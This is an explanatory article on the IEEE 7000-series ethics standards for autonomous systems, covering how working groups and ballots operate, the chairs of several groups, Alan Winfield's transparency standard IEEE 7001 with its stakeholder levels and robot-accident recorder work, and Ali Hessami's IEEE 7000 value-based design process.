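# The chairs of the IEEE 7000-series working groups and their accounts of the drafting

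## What the IEEE 7000 series is and what its chairs do

The IEEE 7000 series is a family of voluntary standards on ethical questions in the design of autonomous and intelligent systems, such as care robots, driverless cars and credit-scoring software. IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers and technologists, publishes the standards, and its IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) manages the drafting. Unpaid volunteers, not IEEE staff, write the texts in working groups, each of which has a chair. Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, chaired the group behind IEEE 7001, on transparency. Ali Hessami chaired the group behind IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for bringing ethical values into system design.

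IEEE puts a P before a standard's number while the standard is still a project. When IEEE approves the standard, it drops the P and adds the year, so P7001 became IEEE 7001-2021.

### From a global initiative to P7000

IEEE SA launched its global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, Alan Winfield calls the launch a watershed because a large standards body set out to write explicit ethical standards, which address clearly stated ethical concerns and try to remove, reduce or at least expose the potential for unethical effects. He argues that every standard rests on some principle, but usually an unspoken one. Safety standards rest on the idea that products should do no harm, and technical standards such as WiFi on the benefits of devices that work together. The British Standards Institution published BS 8611,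 a guide to ethical risk assessment for robots, the same month, and Winfield thinks it is almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics. He was chairing IEEE's P7001 working group when he wrote this, so his praise for IEEE is an insider's.

The initiative's main text is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document that its organisers revised after inviting public comment. More than 1,000 volunteers in thirteen committees worked on it. The second version contained over 100 ethical issues and recommendations, on subjects including personal data, autonomous weapons, law and affective computing (systems that deal with human emotion). The version of March 2019 is confusingly titled *First Edition*. That date comes from *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article by members of one of the working groups who also wrote the document's chapter on well-being. IEEE SA's web page *IEEE P7014.1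 Working Group* still presents *Ethically Aligned Design* as the founding document of the whole effort.

Each of the thirteen committees also had the job of proposing new standards, and the series grew from their proposals. P7000 was the first project the initiative recommended, according to the IEEE Computer Society's announcement, *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016). Its working group first met on 16 September 2016, in Piscataway, New Jersey, and online. The announcement names Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, as a lead developer; she later became the group's vice chair. P7001 followed in December, in direct response to a question in *Ethically Aligned Design* about how to ensure that autonomous systems are transparent. By 2018 fourteen groups were working on P7000 to P7013.

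### From project approval to published standard

Every standard begins with a project authorisation request, a short form that states the scope, the need and the timetable. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a supervising standards committee submits the form to IEEE SA's Standards Board, and approval gives the project four years. The committee can ask for extensions of a year or more. If it does not, IEEE SA may withdraw the project. The supervising committees belong to IEEE's technical societies, and different societies oversaw different 7000 standards. The Computer Society oversaw IEEE 7000, the Vehicular Technology Society oversaw IEEE 7001, and the Reliability Society oversaw IEEE 7009.

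The standards have tended to take longer than planned. The request for P7009, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), projected about 30 active participants, a draft ready for the vote in December 2018 and a finished text in October 2019. The board approved the standard on 20 May 2024 (IEEE, 2024). P7000 took less time, but still almost five years, from June 2016 to June 2021 (IEEE, 2021). P7001 took five years and a day, from 7 December 2016 to 8 December 2021 (IEEE, 2022).

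Working groups draft standards in meetings open to anyone with an interest. IEEE SA maintains a model set of working group rules, which the supervising committees fill in and adapt. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *Common Policies and Procedures for Standards Development* (2024) is one such adaptation. It shows generally how these groups work, but it is newer than most of the drafting in the 7000 series, so the exact rules that applied to Winfield or Hessami in, say, 2018 may have differed. Under the 2024 rules, those who attend the first meeting can become voting members at once. Later arrivals must attend two of the last four meetings and ask to become voting members. Consensus requires at least a majority and a real effort to consider and resolve objections, but not unanimity. Sending a draft to the formal vote requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the supervising committee must then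 agree.

That vote, the ballot, involves a different body of people. IEEE SA invites everyone who has registered an interest, and those who accept (and pay the fee, if they lack voting privileges already) form the balloting group. They classify themselves by interest, for instance as producers, users or academics, and no class may make up more than a third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. To pass, a draft must clear these thresholds:

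- at least 75% of the group return a ballot;
- fewer than 30% of the returned ballots are abstentions;
- at least 75% of the votes for or against are votes to approve, where a vote against counts only if a comment explains it.

Although approval requires 75% of the votes, a standard can pass with the active support of about two-fifths of its balloting group. In a group of 80, the minimum return is 60 ballots, and up to 17 of those may be abstentions. That leaves 43 votes, of which 33 must be in favour. A draft that people care about will usually draw more votes than this.

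Members of the working group must then consider each comment and mark it accepted, revised or rejected, with an explanation unless they adopt the proposed wording as it stands. Members of the public may also comment, without a vote, during a 60-day review that opens with the first ballot. Nobody may pressure a balloter into changing a vote, and under IEEE SA's *Ballot and Comment Resolution Process Guidelines* (2025) the same ban covers the supervising committee. If the group makes substantive changes to the draft, or if objections that balloters have explained remain unresolved, the draft goes back to the balloters for another round of at least ten days, along with the full text of each unresolved objection, the objector's name and the group's reply.

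Once a draft has 75% approval, objectors may raise new points in later rounds only about passages that have changed, passages that the changes affect, or passages already in dispute. The group can set other comments aside for a future edition, and it does not have to resolve every objection. After the required rounds, the supervising committee sends the draft, the unresolved objections and the replies to IEEE SA's review committee, RevCom, and the Standards Board makes the final decision. Someone who thinks the group broke its own procedures can appeal, ultimately to the board, but purely technical disagreements belong in the ballot comments.

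An approved standard stays active for ten years, after which IEEE SA moves it to inactive status unless someone has revised it. For both IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001, the ten years end in 2031.

### What the officers may decide

A chair's authority is mostly over procedure. Under the 2024 model rules, the supervising committee appoints the chair for a four-year term, normally with no more than two terms in a row, and the chair appoints the other officers. The chair calls meetings, sets deadlines, picks the heads of subgroups, decides whether to hold a vote between meetings and answers outside enquiries. These powers matter in a volunteer group, where much depends on who takes on which chapter and by when.

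A chair has less freedom than an ordinary member, though, to influence the content of the standard. Chairs must be objective and not bias discussion. They may put other people's motions to a vote but not make their own, and in a meeting they vote only when their vote could affect the outcome. A chair cannot send a draft to ballot alone, or issue a statement in the group's name without a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of the voting members present can remove a chair, if the supervising committee agrees.

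The vice chair takes over when the chair is absent or has a conflict of interest. The rules also let the chair step aside temporarily to give a technical opinion. The secretary keeps the minutes, the membership lists and the documents.

The model rules don't provide for a technical editor, but some groups have one. The draft of IEEE 7000's international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), reprints the standard's participants page, which lists Annette Reilly as technical editor, Hessami as chair, Spiekermann as vice chair and Zvikomborero Murahwi as secretary. An editor may shape many sentences, but the working group as a whole is responsible for the definitive text, so the editor controls the wording only as far as the group allows.

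Officers may also vote in the ballot, as individuals. Hessami, Spiekermann and Reilly all belonged to the balloting group for IEEE 7000, and so did Ansgar Koene and Laura Musikanski, who chaired the groups on algorithmic bias and well-being. Reilly was also on the Standards Board when it approved the standard. The published list does not record how anyone voted, but it shows that the circle was fairly small and that some people held more than one of the roles of drafter, balloter and board member.

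### The main standards and their chairs

The table lists each working group's chair when its work was completed, with earlier chairs in brackets. Two of the entries are recommended practices, which are IEEE documents that give advice instead of setting requirements as a standard does.

| Standard | Subject | Chair | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Process for addressing ethical concerns in system design | Ali Hessami | Active; also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 |
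| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Alan Winfield | Active; published March 2022 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | Gerlinde Weger (earlier Ansgar Koene) | Active; published January 2025 |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Fail-safe design | Kenneth Wallace (first Danit Gal) | Active; published July 2024 |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Effects on human well-being (recommended practice) | Laura Musikanski (first John C. Havens) | Active; published May 2020 |
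| IEEE 7012-2025 | Machine-readable personal privacy terms | Doc Searls | Published |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy: systems that detect or respond to human emotions | Ben Bland | Published |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner (recommended practice) | Andrew McStay | Published |

So at least three groups changed chairs during drafting. The 2017 request for P7009 lists Danit Gal as chair, and the one for P7010, IEEE's *Wellbeing Metrics Standard for Ethical Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), lists John C. Havens. *IEEE P70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published*, a notice from Horizon, the research institute where Koene had worked, records that he chaired P7003 and names Liz Dowthwaite as the group's secretary.

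IEEE's approval dates can mislead for two of these projects. IEEE (2025) gives September 2023 for IEEE 7003, but P7003 was on Winfield's list of standards in development by 2018. The later date presumably marks a fresh authorisation of work already under way. IEEE (2020) likewise gives November 2019 for IEEE 7010, more than two years after the board first approved the project. In between, the planned standard had become a recommended practice. Counting from November 2019 would wrongly suggest that the well-being group finished drafting in four months.

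The names of the chairs of IEEE 7012, IEEE 7014 and IEEE 7014.1 come from IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*, a committee's list of its current projects and published standards. The list includes P7011, on rating the trustworthiness of news sources, which is one of the original fourteen projects and is still unfinished. Karen Bennet is its acting chair. The list also includes many later projects, such as P7022, on generative and agentic AI in business applications.

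### Voluntary use and personal views

According to the notice at the front of IEEE 7000, use of an IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", so organisations are free to ignore a standard that a chair has completed. The notice also states that IEEE does not independently test or verify the contents of its standards, and that following one does not in itself mean that a company has complied with any law.

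Winfield saw several ways in which such a standard could still gain force. Licensing authorities could require compliance before a safety-critical system may operate, and he thought P7001 and P7009 were candidates for this. Governments could make compliance a condition of procurement contracts, which might suit the standards on data, privacy and bias. He also expected companies to seek an advantage with ethically minded customers, and engineers to press their employers to comply, based on the codes of their professional bodies. He made these predictions before any of the fourteen standards was finished.

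The other limit is on what chairs say in public. IEEE SA requires participants who speak about its standards in any medium to make clear that the opinions are their own, unless it has authorised the statement. Contributions to the drafting and the ballot are exempt. Chairs and their colleagues follow the rule in print. For example, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the draft transparency standard, states in a footnote that it represents only its authors' views and not necessarily those of the working group or IEEE.

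The rule matters more because the official record of the drafting is thin. Under the model rules, minutes contain motions, results and a brief summary of each technical discussion, but may not attribute comments to particular people. Only an officer may record a meeting, solely to prepare the minutes, and must delete the recording afterwards. Ballot objections carry names, but they circulate within the balloting group. To learn what was argued in meetings and by whom, an outsider depends largely on what the participants later chose to publish, each speaking for themselves.

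## Alan Winfield and the transparency standard

Winfield's case for a transparency standard starts from the idea, which he called radical, that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He made the case in *The infrastructure of life part 2*, a Robohub blog post from February 2017, two months after IEEE approved the P7001 project. The post covers software as well as robots. Winfield wrote that a silly book recommendation does nobody much harm, but that the harm could be serious if very large numbers of people come to believe that global warming is false. He therefore counted search engines among safety-critical systems.

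He also argued that transparency means different things to different people. An elderly woman does not need to understand her care robot as the engineer who repairs it does. Winfield listed five groups:

- users, who should be able to ask a robot why it just did something and get an intelligible reply;
- safety certification agencies, which need technical details and verified test results;
- accident investigators, who need a log of what happened before and during an accident;
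- lawyers and other expert witnesses, who have to give evidence afterwards;
- wider society, which needs accessible explanations of the kind found in science documentaries.

Winfield described the list as a work in progress, but the working group kept all five groups on it through almost five years of drafting. He also thought it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without a data recorder, but a voluntary standard cannot make it illegal.

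### From the Principles of Robotics to P7001

Winfield came to standards through public engagement. His employer, the University of the West of England, reports in *Robot ethics to ethical robots* that he ran two projects on robots and society funded by the EPSRC, a British research council. The council asked him to present the findings and then to help organise the workshop that produced the EPSRC Principles of Robotics. The fourth of the five principles is that robots should not deceive vulnerable users and that their machine nature should be transparent. This is much narrower than the later aim of P7001, because it only requires users to know that they are dealing with a machine.

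The principles prompted the British Standards Institution to set up the group that wrote BS 8611, its guide to ethical risk assessment. Winfield said in a 2019 lecture that BS 8611 covers 20 ethical hazards and advises how to reduce each one and check that the remedy works. His work on the principles and with the institution led to an invitation to join IEEE's ethics initiative, where he was founding co-chair of the committee on general principles. Transparency was one of those general principles, and he led the proposal to turn it into a standard.

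The university wrote this account for a national assessment that rewards evidence of impact, so it had a reason to emphasize how directly its research led to results. In one place it overstates the link. It presents the P7001 proposal as drawing on two papers by Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford, but these came out in 2017 and 2018, after IEEE had approved the project. The ideas may be older than the papers.

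IEEE credits 21 people with the finished text. Eleanor (Nell) Watson is listed second, after Winfield. The list is alphabetical from the fifth name onwards, which suggests that the first four (Winfield, Watson, Takashi Egawa and Emily Barwell) had special roles. Watson may well have been vice chair, but the list gives no titles. Watson and twelve others also wrote the 2021 paper on the draft. Nine of the thirteen worked at universities and four at companies.

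### How the group made transparency testable

The group first had to work out how to measure transparency, since it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. Winfield and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that the group looked at what people can find out. After an accident, for example, an investigator may have no way to discover the cause, or may have a detailed timeline of events. The group could set thresholds between such extremes.

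Early in the drafting, the working group settled on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable), with a separate scale for each of the five stakeholder groups. Each level is a written description of a property, and the assessor decides only whether that property is demonstrably present. The working group chose five levels as a compromise, to make the scale reasonably fine while keeping each level noticeably different from the next.

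The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. A manual or a record of development decisions can therefore count.

The group then had to decide how demanding the standard should be. It set only level 1 at what most well-designed systems already met and made the higher levels progressively harder, in some cases requiring techniques that were still being researched. The other 7000 projects were also going well beyond traditional standards, and the group expected AI to advance quickly. It left artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness to a later revision.

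The table shows the levels for two of the groups, based on the 2021 paper's shortened version for robots. That paper describes the draft, so the published standard's wording may differ.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
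| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A level 2 log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A level 3 log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
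| 5 | Not defined | Level 4, plus tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not, so a designer may offer the simulation without the manual. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates why the higher investigator levels matter with the example of driverless cars, whose simple recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

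In 2021 the authors thought user levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot can now answer either question fluently, but the draft's definition requires the answer to be honest and relevant to the real causes of the action.

### RoboTED and the meaning of "compliant"

To show how an assessment works, Winfield and colleagues invented RoboTED, a robot teddy bear. It connects to the internet, talks through a chatbot, recognises faces with the cameras in its eyes and shuffles about on motorised limbs. In an earlier exercise they had assessed the bear's ethical risks, which ranged from overheating batteries to a child coming to believe that the bear cares for them. They also noticed that the bear kept no log, so nobody could have investigated an accident properly. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added a recorder. RoboTED then scores as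 follows:

- Users, levels 1 and 2. Parents get a manual that explains risks such as addiction and over-trust, and there is an interactive online guide for parents and children.
- General public, level 1. The bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up.
- Certification agencies, level 2. The bear has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the makers validated it.
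- Accident investigators, level 2. The recorder logs inputs, commands and outputs.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses, level 2. They can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

Without the recorder, the investigators' score would presumably have been 0.

A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group. For users, level 1 is a manual, which practically every robot already has, so almost any manufacturer could claim compliance. Winfield and his co-authors accept this, and they therefore call a bare statement that a system is "compliant" misleading and want companies to report the result for each group. They do not expect every system to score highly, because the right level depends on the harm a system could do. P7001 does not set that level, so designers should work it out through an ethical risk assessment, for instance under BS 8611.

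A second example reverses the process, with a fictional company, nextVac, setting transparency targets for a hospital cleaning robot before designing it. The company aims for level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers, which means full audit trails of its quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance. It also has to explain why it is not aiming higher elsewhere. The robot has few behaviours and does not learn, for example, so the company sees no need to log the reasons for the robot's decisions.

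A real nextVac would have struggled to meet its target of Level 3 for investigators, which requires a log that follows an existing standard. The authors point out that no such standard existed for robots in general.

### What made the drafting hard

As far as the authors knew, nobody had tried to write a standard on transparency before. The field was young, so the group found it hard to judge what it could reasonably require at the time, let alone over the standard's lifetime. Deep neural networks were the hardest case, because it was unclear whether a network is transparent if engineers can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its overall behaviour.

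Members also disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or people needed an explanation. An explanation is easier to use, but it is the system's interpretation of events and may introduce errors or bias. Sometimes the group could not foresee why a particular set of people would want transparency, which left it little basis for choosing a requirement or a test.

More transparency can also do harm. The paper cites research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. Secrecy is often a first line of defence in security, and an explanation from RoboTED might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Each definition also had to be general enough for both cars and chatbots, yet precise enough for a yes-or-no answer.

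The authors concede that P7001 gives no detailed advice on how to achieve its levels, and that some of the higher ones depend on techniques that were not ready, such as verification of systems that learn. They argue that assessing machine learning systems under P7001 is still worthwhile, especially when it exposes gaps, because it lets people be "rigorously transparent about transparency". That is a fair defence of the scale, but these assessments only help the public if companies choose to publish poor scores.

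### Outside assessment and use

The most detailed outside assessment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, compared eight IEEE documents with the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. Expert reviewers agreed on a score between 0 and 1 for how broadly and deeply each document covered each article of the Act. The P7001 draft scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency.

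P7001, though a transparency standard, did worst on transparency because the Act's article on the subject is largely about what belongs in the instructions for use, while P7001 is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour. On human oversight, the draft would help people understand a system but offered little on how they could intervene. The scores are rough judgements of one draft against another, and the reviewers describe them as indicative only.

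The reviewers found terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" too vague for assessors to apply the yes-or-no test consistently. They also doubted that anyone could systematically assess the highest levels, such as those that require explanations in natural language. Winfield's group wanted to challenge designers, while the Commission was looking for mature, proven methods. The reviewers thought explainable AI was still at an early stage and that some of its explanations might not reflect how a system had actually reached its decision. They still recommended that European standards bodies borrow from P7001, above all on record keeping.

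There is little evidence that anyone uses the finished standard. The clearest case is *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, which reports an experiment on how people respond to service robots. One condition of the experiment was based on IEEE 7001's provisions for non-expert users and the public. In that condition, the robot gave people more information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, but neither is evidence that a company has applied it.

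Companies may be using the standard privately, since it is free to read and nobody has to report using it. The 2021 paper proposed that another sign of success would be a family of more specific standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as vehicles and healthcare. But IEEE lists no further projects or standards from the working group.

### The ethical black box and the staged accidents

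Much of Winfield's later work concerns investigating robot accidents. Winfield (2025), in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, describes presenting this work with Pericle Salvini of Oxford at a meeting of around 650 people.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasons for this work. Winfield and his colleagues imagine a grandmother lying on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. To find out what happened, her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill. They expect such accidents to be more common than industrial ones, because factory robots usually work inside safety cages with trained operators, while social robots (those that work among people) meet children and frail adults in cluttered homes. They had little data to test this forecast. Even for industrial robots, a search of US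 labour department records going back to 1984 found only 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal.

Winfield and Jirotka had proposed a remedy in 2017, an "ethical black box" that would be the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield (2019), in *What's the worst that could happen*, argued that the law should require one in every robot and in some AI systems. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft open standard for the device, free for anyone to use. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. One field holds a code for each decision and the reason for it.

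A finished version could supply the logging standard that investigator level 3 needs, at least for social robots, and the field for reasons would serve level 4. But that field is optional in the draft, as are the fields for sensors and motors. The compulsory fields in the records of the robot's operation are little more than the time and a checksum for detecting corrupted data, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave an investigator with almost no information. Winfield called the draft incomplete when he published it and asked for comments. The authors also note that the log could help a robot answer "why did you just do that?", but the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule.

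RoboTIPS, a five-year project led by Jirotka, tested the recorder in staged accidents. In April 2022, volunteers in Bristol piloted the first accident, acting out a version of the grandmother story with a man called Ross as the victim. Only the volunteer playing Ross knew the full scenario. Two investigators from Oxford examined the robot, its log and the scene, and interviewed the witnesses, who were not always reliable. According to Winfield, the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident.

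The organisers originally planned to stage accidents with a care robot, a toy and a driverless car. By the third exercise, in February 2024, they had switched to an exoskeleton, worn to support the upper body during lifting. Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation who co-wrote the 2020 paper, was the lead investigator. Winfield judged that he and his colleague had worked out what happened "with reasonable accuracy". In both exercises the project team had devised the accident, and the investigators had the log as well as the witnesses. The results suggest the method is workable, but they do not show how much the recorder added.

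Aviation, which Winfield uses as his model, also raises a difficulty for P7001. Winfield and colleagues explain that air accident investigators look for lessons rather than blame, and that nobody may use what they collect in a major investigation to pursue legal claims. Under P7001, however, lawyers would draw on the information available to investigators. Anyone drafting a law on robot accidents would have to decide which approach takes priority.

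### The case for regulation

Recorders and investigations achieve little if companies can choose not to use them. Winfield and Studley (2023) write in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that ethics underpins standards and standards underpin regulation. Regulators need standards to measure products against. In Britain, for example, following the wiring standard BS 7671 is the most widely accepted way for electricians to show that they have complied with the law.

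In Britain, a care robot used in a hospital or care home arguably falls under the workplace safety regulator. If a family uses the same robot at home, no regulator oversees it, and no agency is responsible for investigating accidents.

Winfield has also lost patience with voluntary promises. In 2019 he counted at least 22 sets of ethical principles for AI published since January 2017, some by large technology companies, and found little evidence that they had changed how those companies behaved. He and Jirotka had proposed that organisations adopt an ethical code, train everyone in ethics, practise responsible innovation and publish transparency reports. Their last requirement, perhaps the hardest, was that organisations really believe in ethics.

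In a talk in May 2021, Winfield compared this with the quality movement in manufacturing. British manufacturers learned in the 1970s that they could not get quality just by appointing an inspector, and he thought appointing an ethics officer or board was equally insufficient. But competition had forced manufacturers to change, which in the car industry came from better-built Japanese models. The biggest AI companies faced no such pressure, he argued, so regulation was "both necessary and inevitable". This differed from his earlier hope that companies would adopt ethical standards to attract ethically minded customers.

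At the Paris conference in 2025 he lobbied for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and the organisers included this in their call to action. He still supports standards, which were the subject of his March 2026 interview on a robotics podcast, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148*.

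## Ali Hessami, the IEEE 7000 process and the certification programme

Unlike IEEE 7001, which covers only transparency, IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to the organisation building the system and sets out how to make that choice and act on it. Its chair, Ali Hessami, is a systems engineer at the London firm Vega Systems with a background in safety-critical control systems. According to CPDP's conference profile, *Ali Hessami*, he also represents the UK on European and international committees for safety, cybersecurity and AI standards.

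### Who led the working group

Hessami joined the P7000 working group in 2017, the year after the project began. Its first chair was John C. Havens, executive director of IEEE's ethics initiative. Havens described the group's aims in a piece for Standards University, an IEEE educational site, when the series had only three projects. He wrote that many engineers did not know that methods for designing around values existed, and that the word "ethics" made them think of compliance and whistle-blowing. Newcomers also expected the standard to favour one moral theory, which it would not. Havens wanted P7000 to lead to certification, so that an organisation could prove it had analysed the values of the people affected and designed its product accordingly.

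The date of the handover is unclear. Havens was chairing the well-being group, P7010, in 2017, and Hessami was chairing P7000 by 2019, when he spoke at the World Science Forum, whose website carries the profile *Professor Alireza Hessami*. Havens later voted on the finished draft, and the working group thanks him by name in the standard.

Hessami's CPDP profile lists him as chair and technical editor of IEEE 7000. The standard names Annette Reilly as technical editor, but it lists only those in post when the group finished, so Hessami may have held the role earlier. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes the vice chair, Sarah Spiekermann, as the main author and editor of the initial drafts. Her co-author, Till Winkler, was her doctoral student and a member of the group.

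### From a value to a requirement

IEEE 7000 consists of four main processes and a fifth, for transparency, that runs alongside them. They closely follow Value-based Engineering, Spiekermann's method for turning the values of affected people into system requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler tried the method on a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. The case predates the finished standard, but it shows what each process involves:

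- **Concept of operations and context.** The team describes the system, the outside services it depends on and everyone it affects. The start-up's list had 20 stakeholders, including elderly people without internet access, uninsured patients who did not speak the language, and young doctors who had not yet earned a reputation.
- **Finding and ranking values.** Stakeholders' representatives came up with 467 possible effects on values, 214 of them negative. The business plan had mentioned 12 values. The researchers sorted the ideas into 14 clusters, and the chief executive put equality first: every patient should be able to see a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance.
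- **Ethical value requirements.** The team works out what the value means in practice and writes requirements to match. Equality would mean little if the recommended specialists turned these patients away, so the company had to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price.
- **Risk-based design.** For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a safeguard. Doctors might take less care with uninsured patients, for example, so the software could hide a patient's insurance status from them.
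- **Transparency management.** The team records the chain from value to design feature and explains its decisions to stakeholders.

The researchers illustrate equality with five organisational requirements. No programmer could have met them alone, so the method involves senior managers from the start.

To find values, the team asks stakeholders three questions, each based on a moral theory. What good and bad consequences would the system have if many people used it (utilitarianism)? How would it affect people's character (virtue ethics)? Which of the values at stake would they want everyone to protect (duty ethics)? In the telemedicine case, stakeholders had the most ideas in response to the first question and the most original ones in response to the second, such as that doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest.

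All three theories come from Western philosophy, which is an obvious weakness in a global standard. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that Confucian and Buddhist traditions also have ideas of virtuous character, and that people everywhere recognise duties. Their method requires a fourth question, drawn from the philosophy of the region where the system will operate. The researchers left this question out of the telemedicine study, so the study did not test whether it corrects the Western bias.

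Ranking values is harder to defend philosophically. Spiekermann draws on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's preferences and form a natural hierarchy. In this hierarchy, respect ranks above efficiency because people want respect for its own sake and efficiency only for what it brings. A company can use the standard without accepting any of this. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) reproduces the criteria for ranking, which include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities.

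### Five years of drafting

Spiekermann gives the fullest account of the drafting in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022). She divides it into three phases. The first began in 2016 with her textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*. Members used two surveys to set out what they wanted from the standard, and the group consulted industry, experts and the existing literature. It decided not to write mainly about AI or algorithms, because that would have narrowed the standard too much. Many members stressed that engineers lacked the time and freedom to work on anything beyond a system's basic functions. The group was also concerned about what it called "the two-domain problem", in which managers plan new products in one process and engineers build them in another, so ethical requirements can get lost in between. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017.

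In the second phase, four subgroups worked on the order of the processes, the control of data across connected services, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. The members working on the processes had to fit a careful, documented study of values into agile development, in which programmers work in short cycles and write little documentation. The group also struggled to explain moral philosophy to engineers, who might not know terms such as "personal maxims". This phase produced the 2018 draft, which was then tested in case studies.

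Two years of revision followed. The group answered more than 1,000 comments from three ballots, according to Spiekermann, and IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The 2020 paper counts more than 1,000 comments and change requests from four commenting periods between 2017 and 2020, so the total may include comments on early drafts as well as formal ballot comments.

Spiekermann counts 154 experts who took part at some point, 34 of them as working group members. The standard lists 43 members, including the officers. The final vote involved 77 people, and 93% approved. Eighteen of the 77 are also on the list of members.

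The members argued about basic questions throughout. Spiekermann recalls "endless and fierce discussions" about what the word "design" means, whether an ethical system should have "zero fault tolerance", and how values, which nobody can see, get into a system. They also debated whether pursuing profit was compatible with ethics at all, and how a global standard could respect human rights that not every country accepts. She thinks disagreements about ethics became emotional because they touched on personal convictions. She called leading and completing the project one of the "most painful and difficult" endeavours of her life, though she is proud of the result.

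Spiekermann wanted to use Scheler's term "value qualities" for the ways a value appears in practice, such as confidentiality for security, but the group chose "value demonstrators". She has also acknowledged that many small decisions were not unanimous and that she considers some of the standard's definitions less than ideal.

The text then went to ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, under a fast-track agreement with IEEE. Voting ran from May to October 2022, and ISO/IEC/IEEE released the international edition that November.

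### Hessami's account

Hessami has said little publicly about the drafting. *A Unifying Standard for Ethical Excellence in AI Systems* (Amavasai and Hessami, 2025), a company blog post from March 2025, is the closest thing to an account, and it contains almost nothing about the working group's debates. It covers the difficulties companies face in adopting the standard: people from different cultures disagree about what counts as an ethical concern, nobody can foresee every effect of a complex system, and the work takes time, expertise and money.

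The post shows how a safety engineer reads the standard. Amavasai and Hessami present IEEE 7000 as a process for finding, analysing and reducing ethical risks, in which a team judges how likely each concern is and how severe its consequences would be. They also emphasize the "Case for Ethics", a standard template in which those responsible justify their claim to have met the requirements. Spiekermann puts more weight on the good a system could do. She and Winkler advised the telemedicine company to put knowledge first and become a place where doctors help one another with difficult cases, which is a different business rather than just a less risky version of the same one.

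Amavasai and Hessami acknowledge that IEEE 7000 ends with design, so it does not cover problems that appear once people are using a system or after someone has retrained it. They expect a future version to cover monitoring, but IEEE lists no active project for the working group.

### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

IEEE pursued Havens's aim of certification through a separate programme, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which it launched in 2018 and now calls CertifAIEd. The chair was Meeri Haataja, who also led the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme. According to the launch announcement in ITOps Times, the founding members included Accenture, the City of Vienna, Finland's finance ministry and Hessami's employer, Vega Systems. Hessami became vice chair and "process architect" in November 2018.

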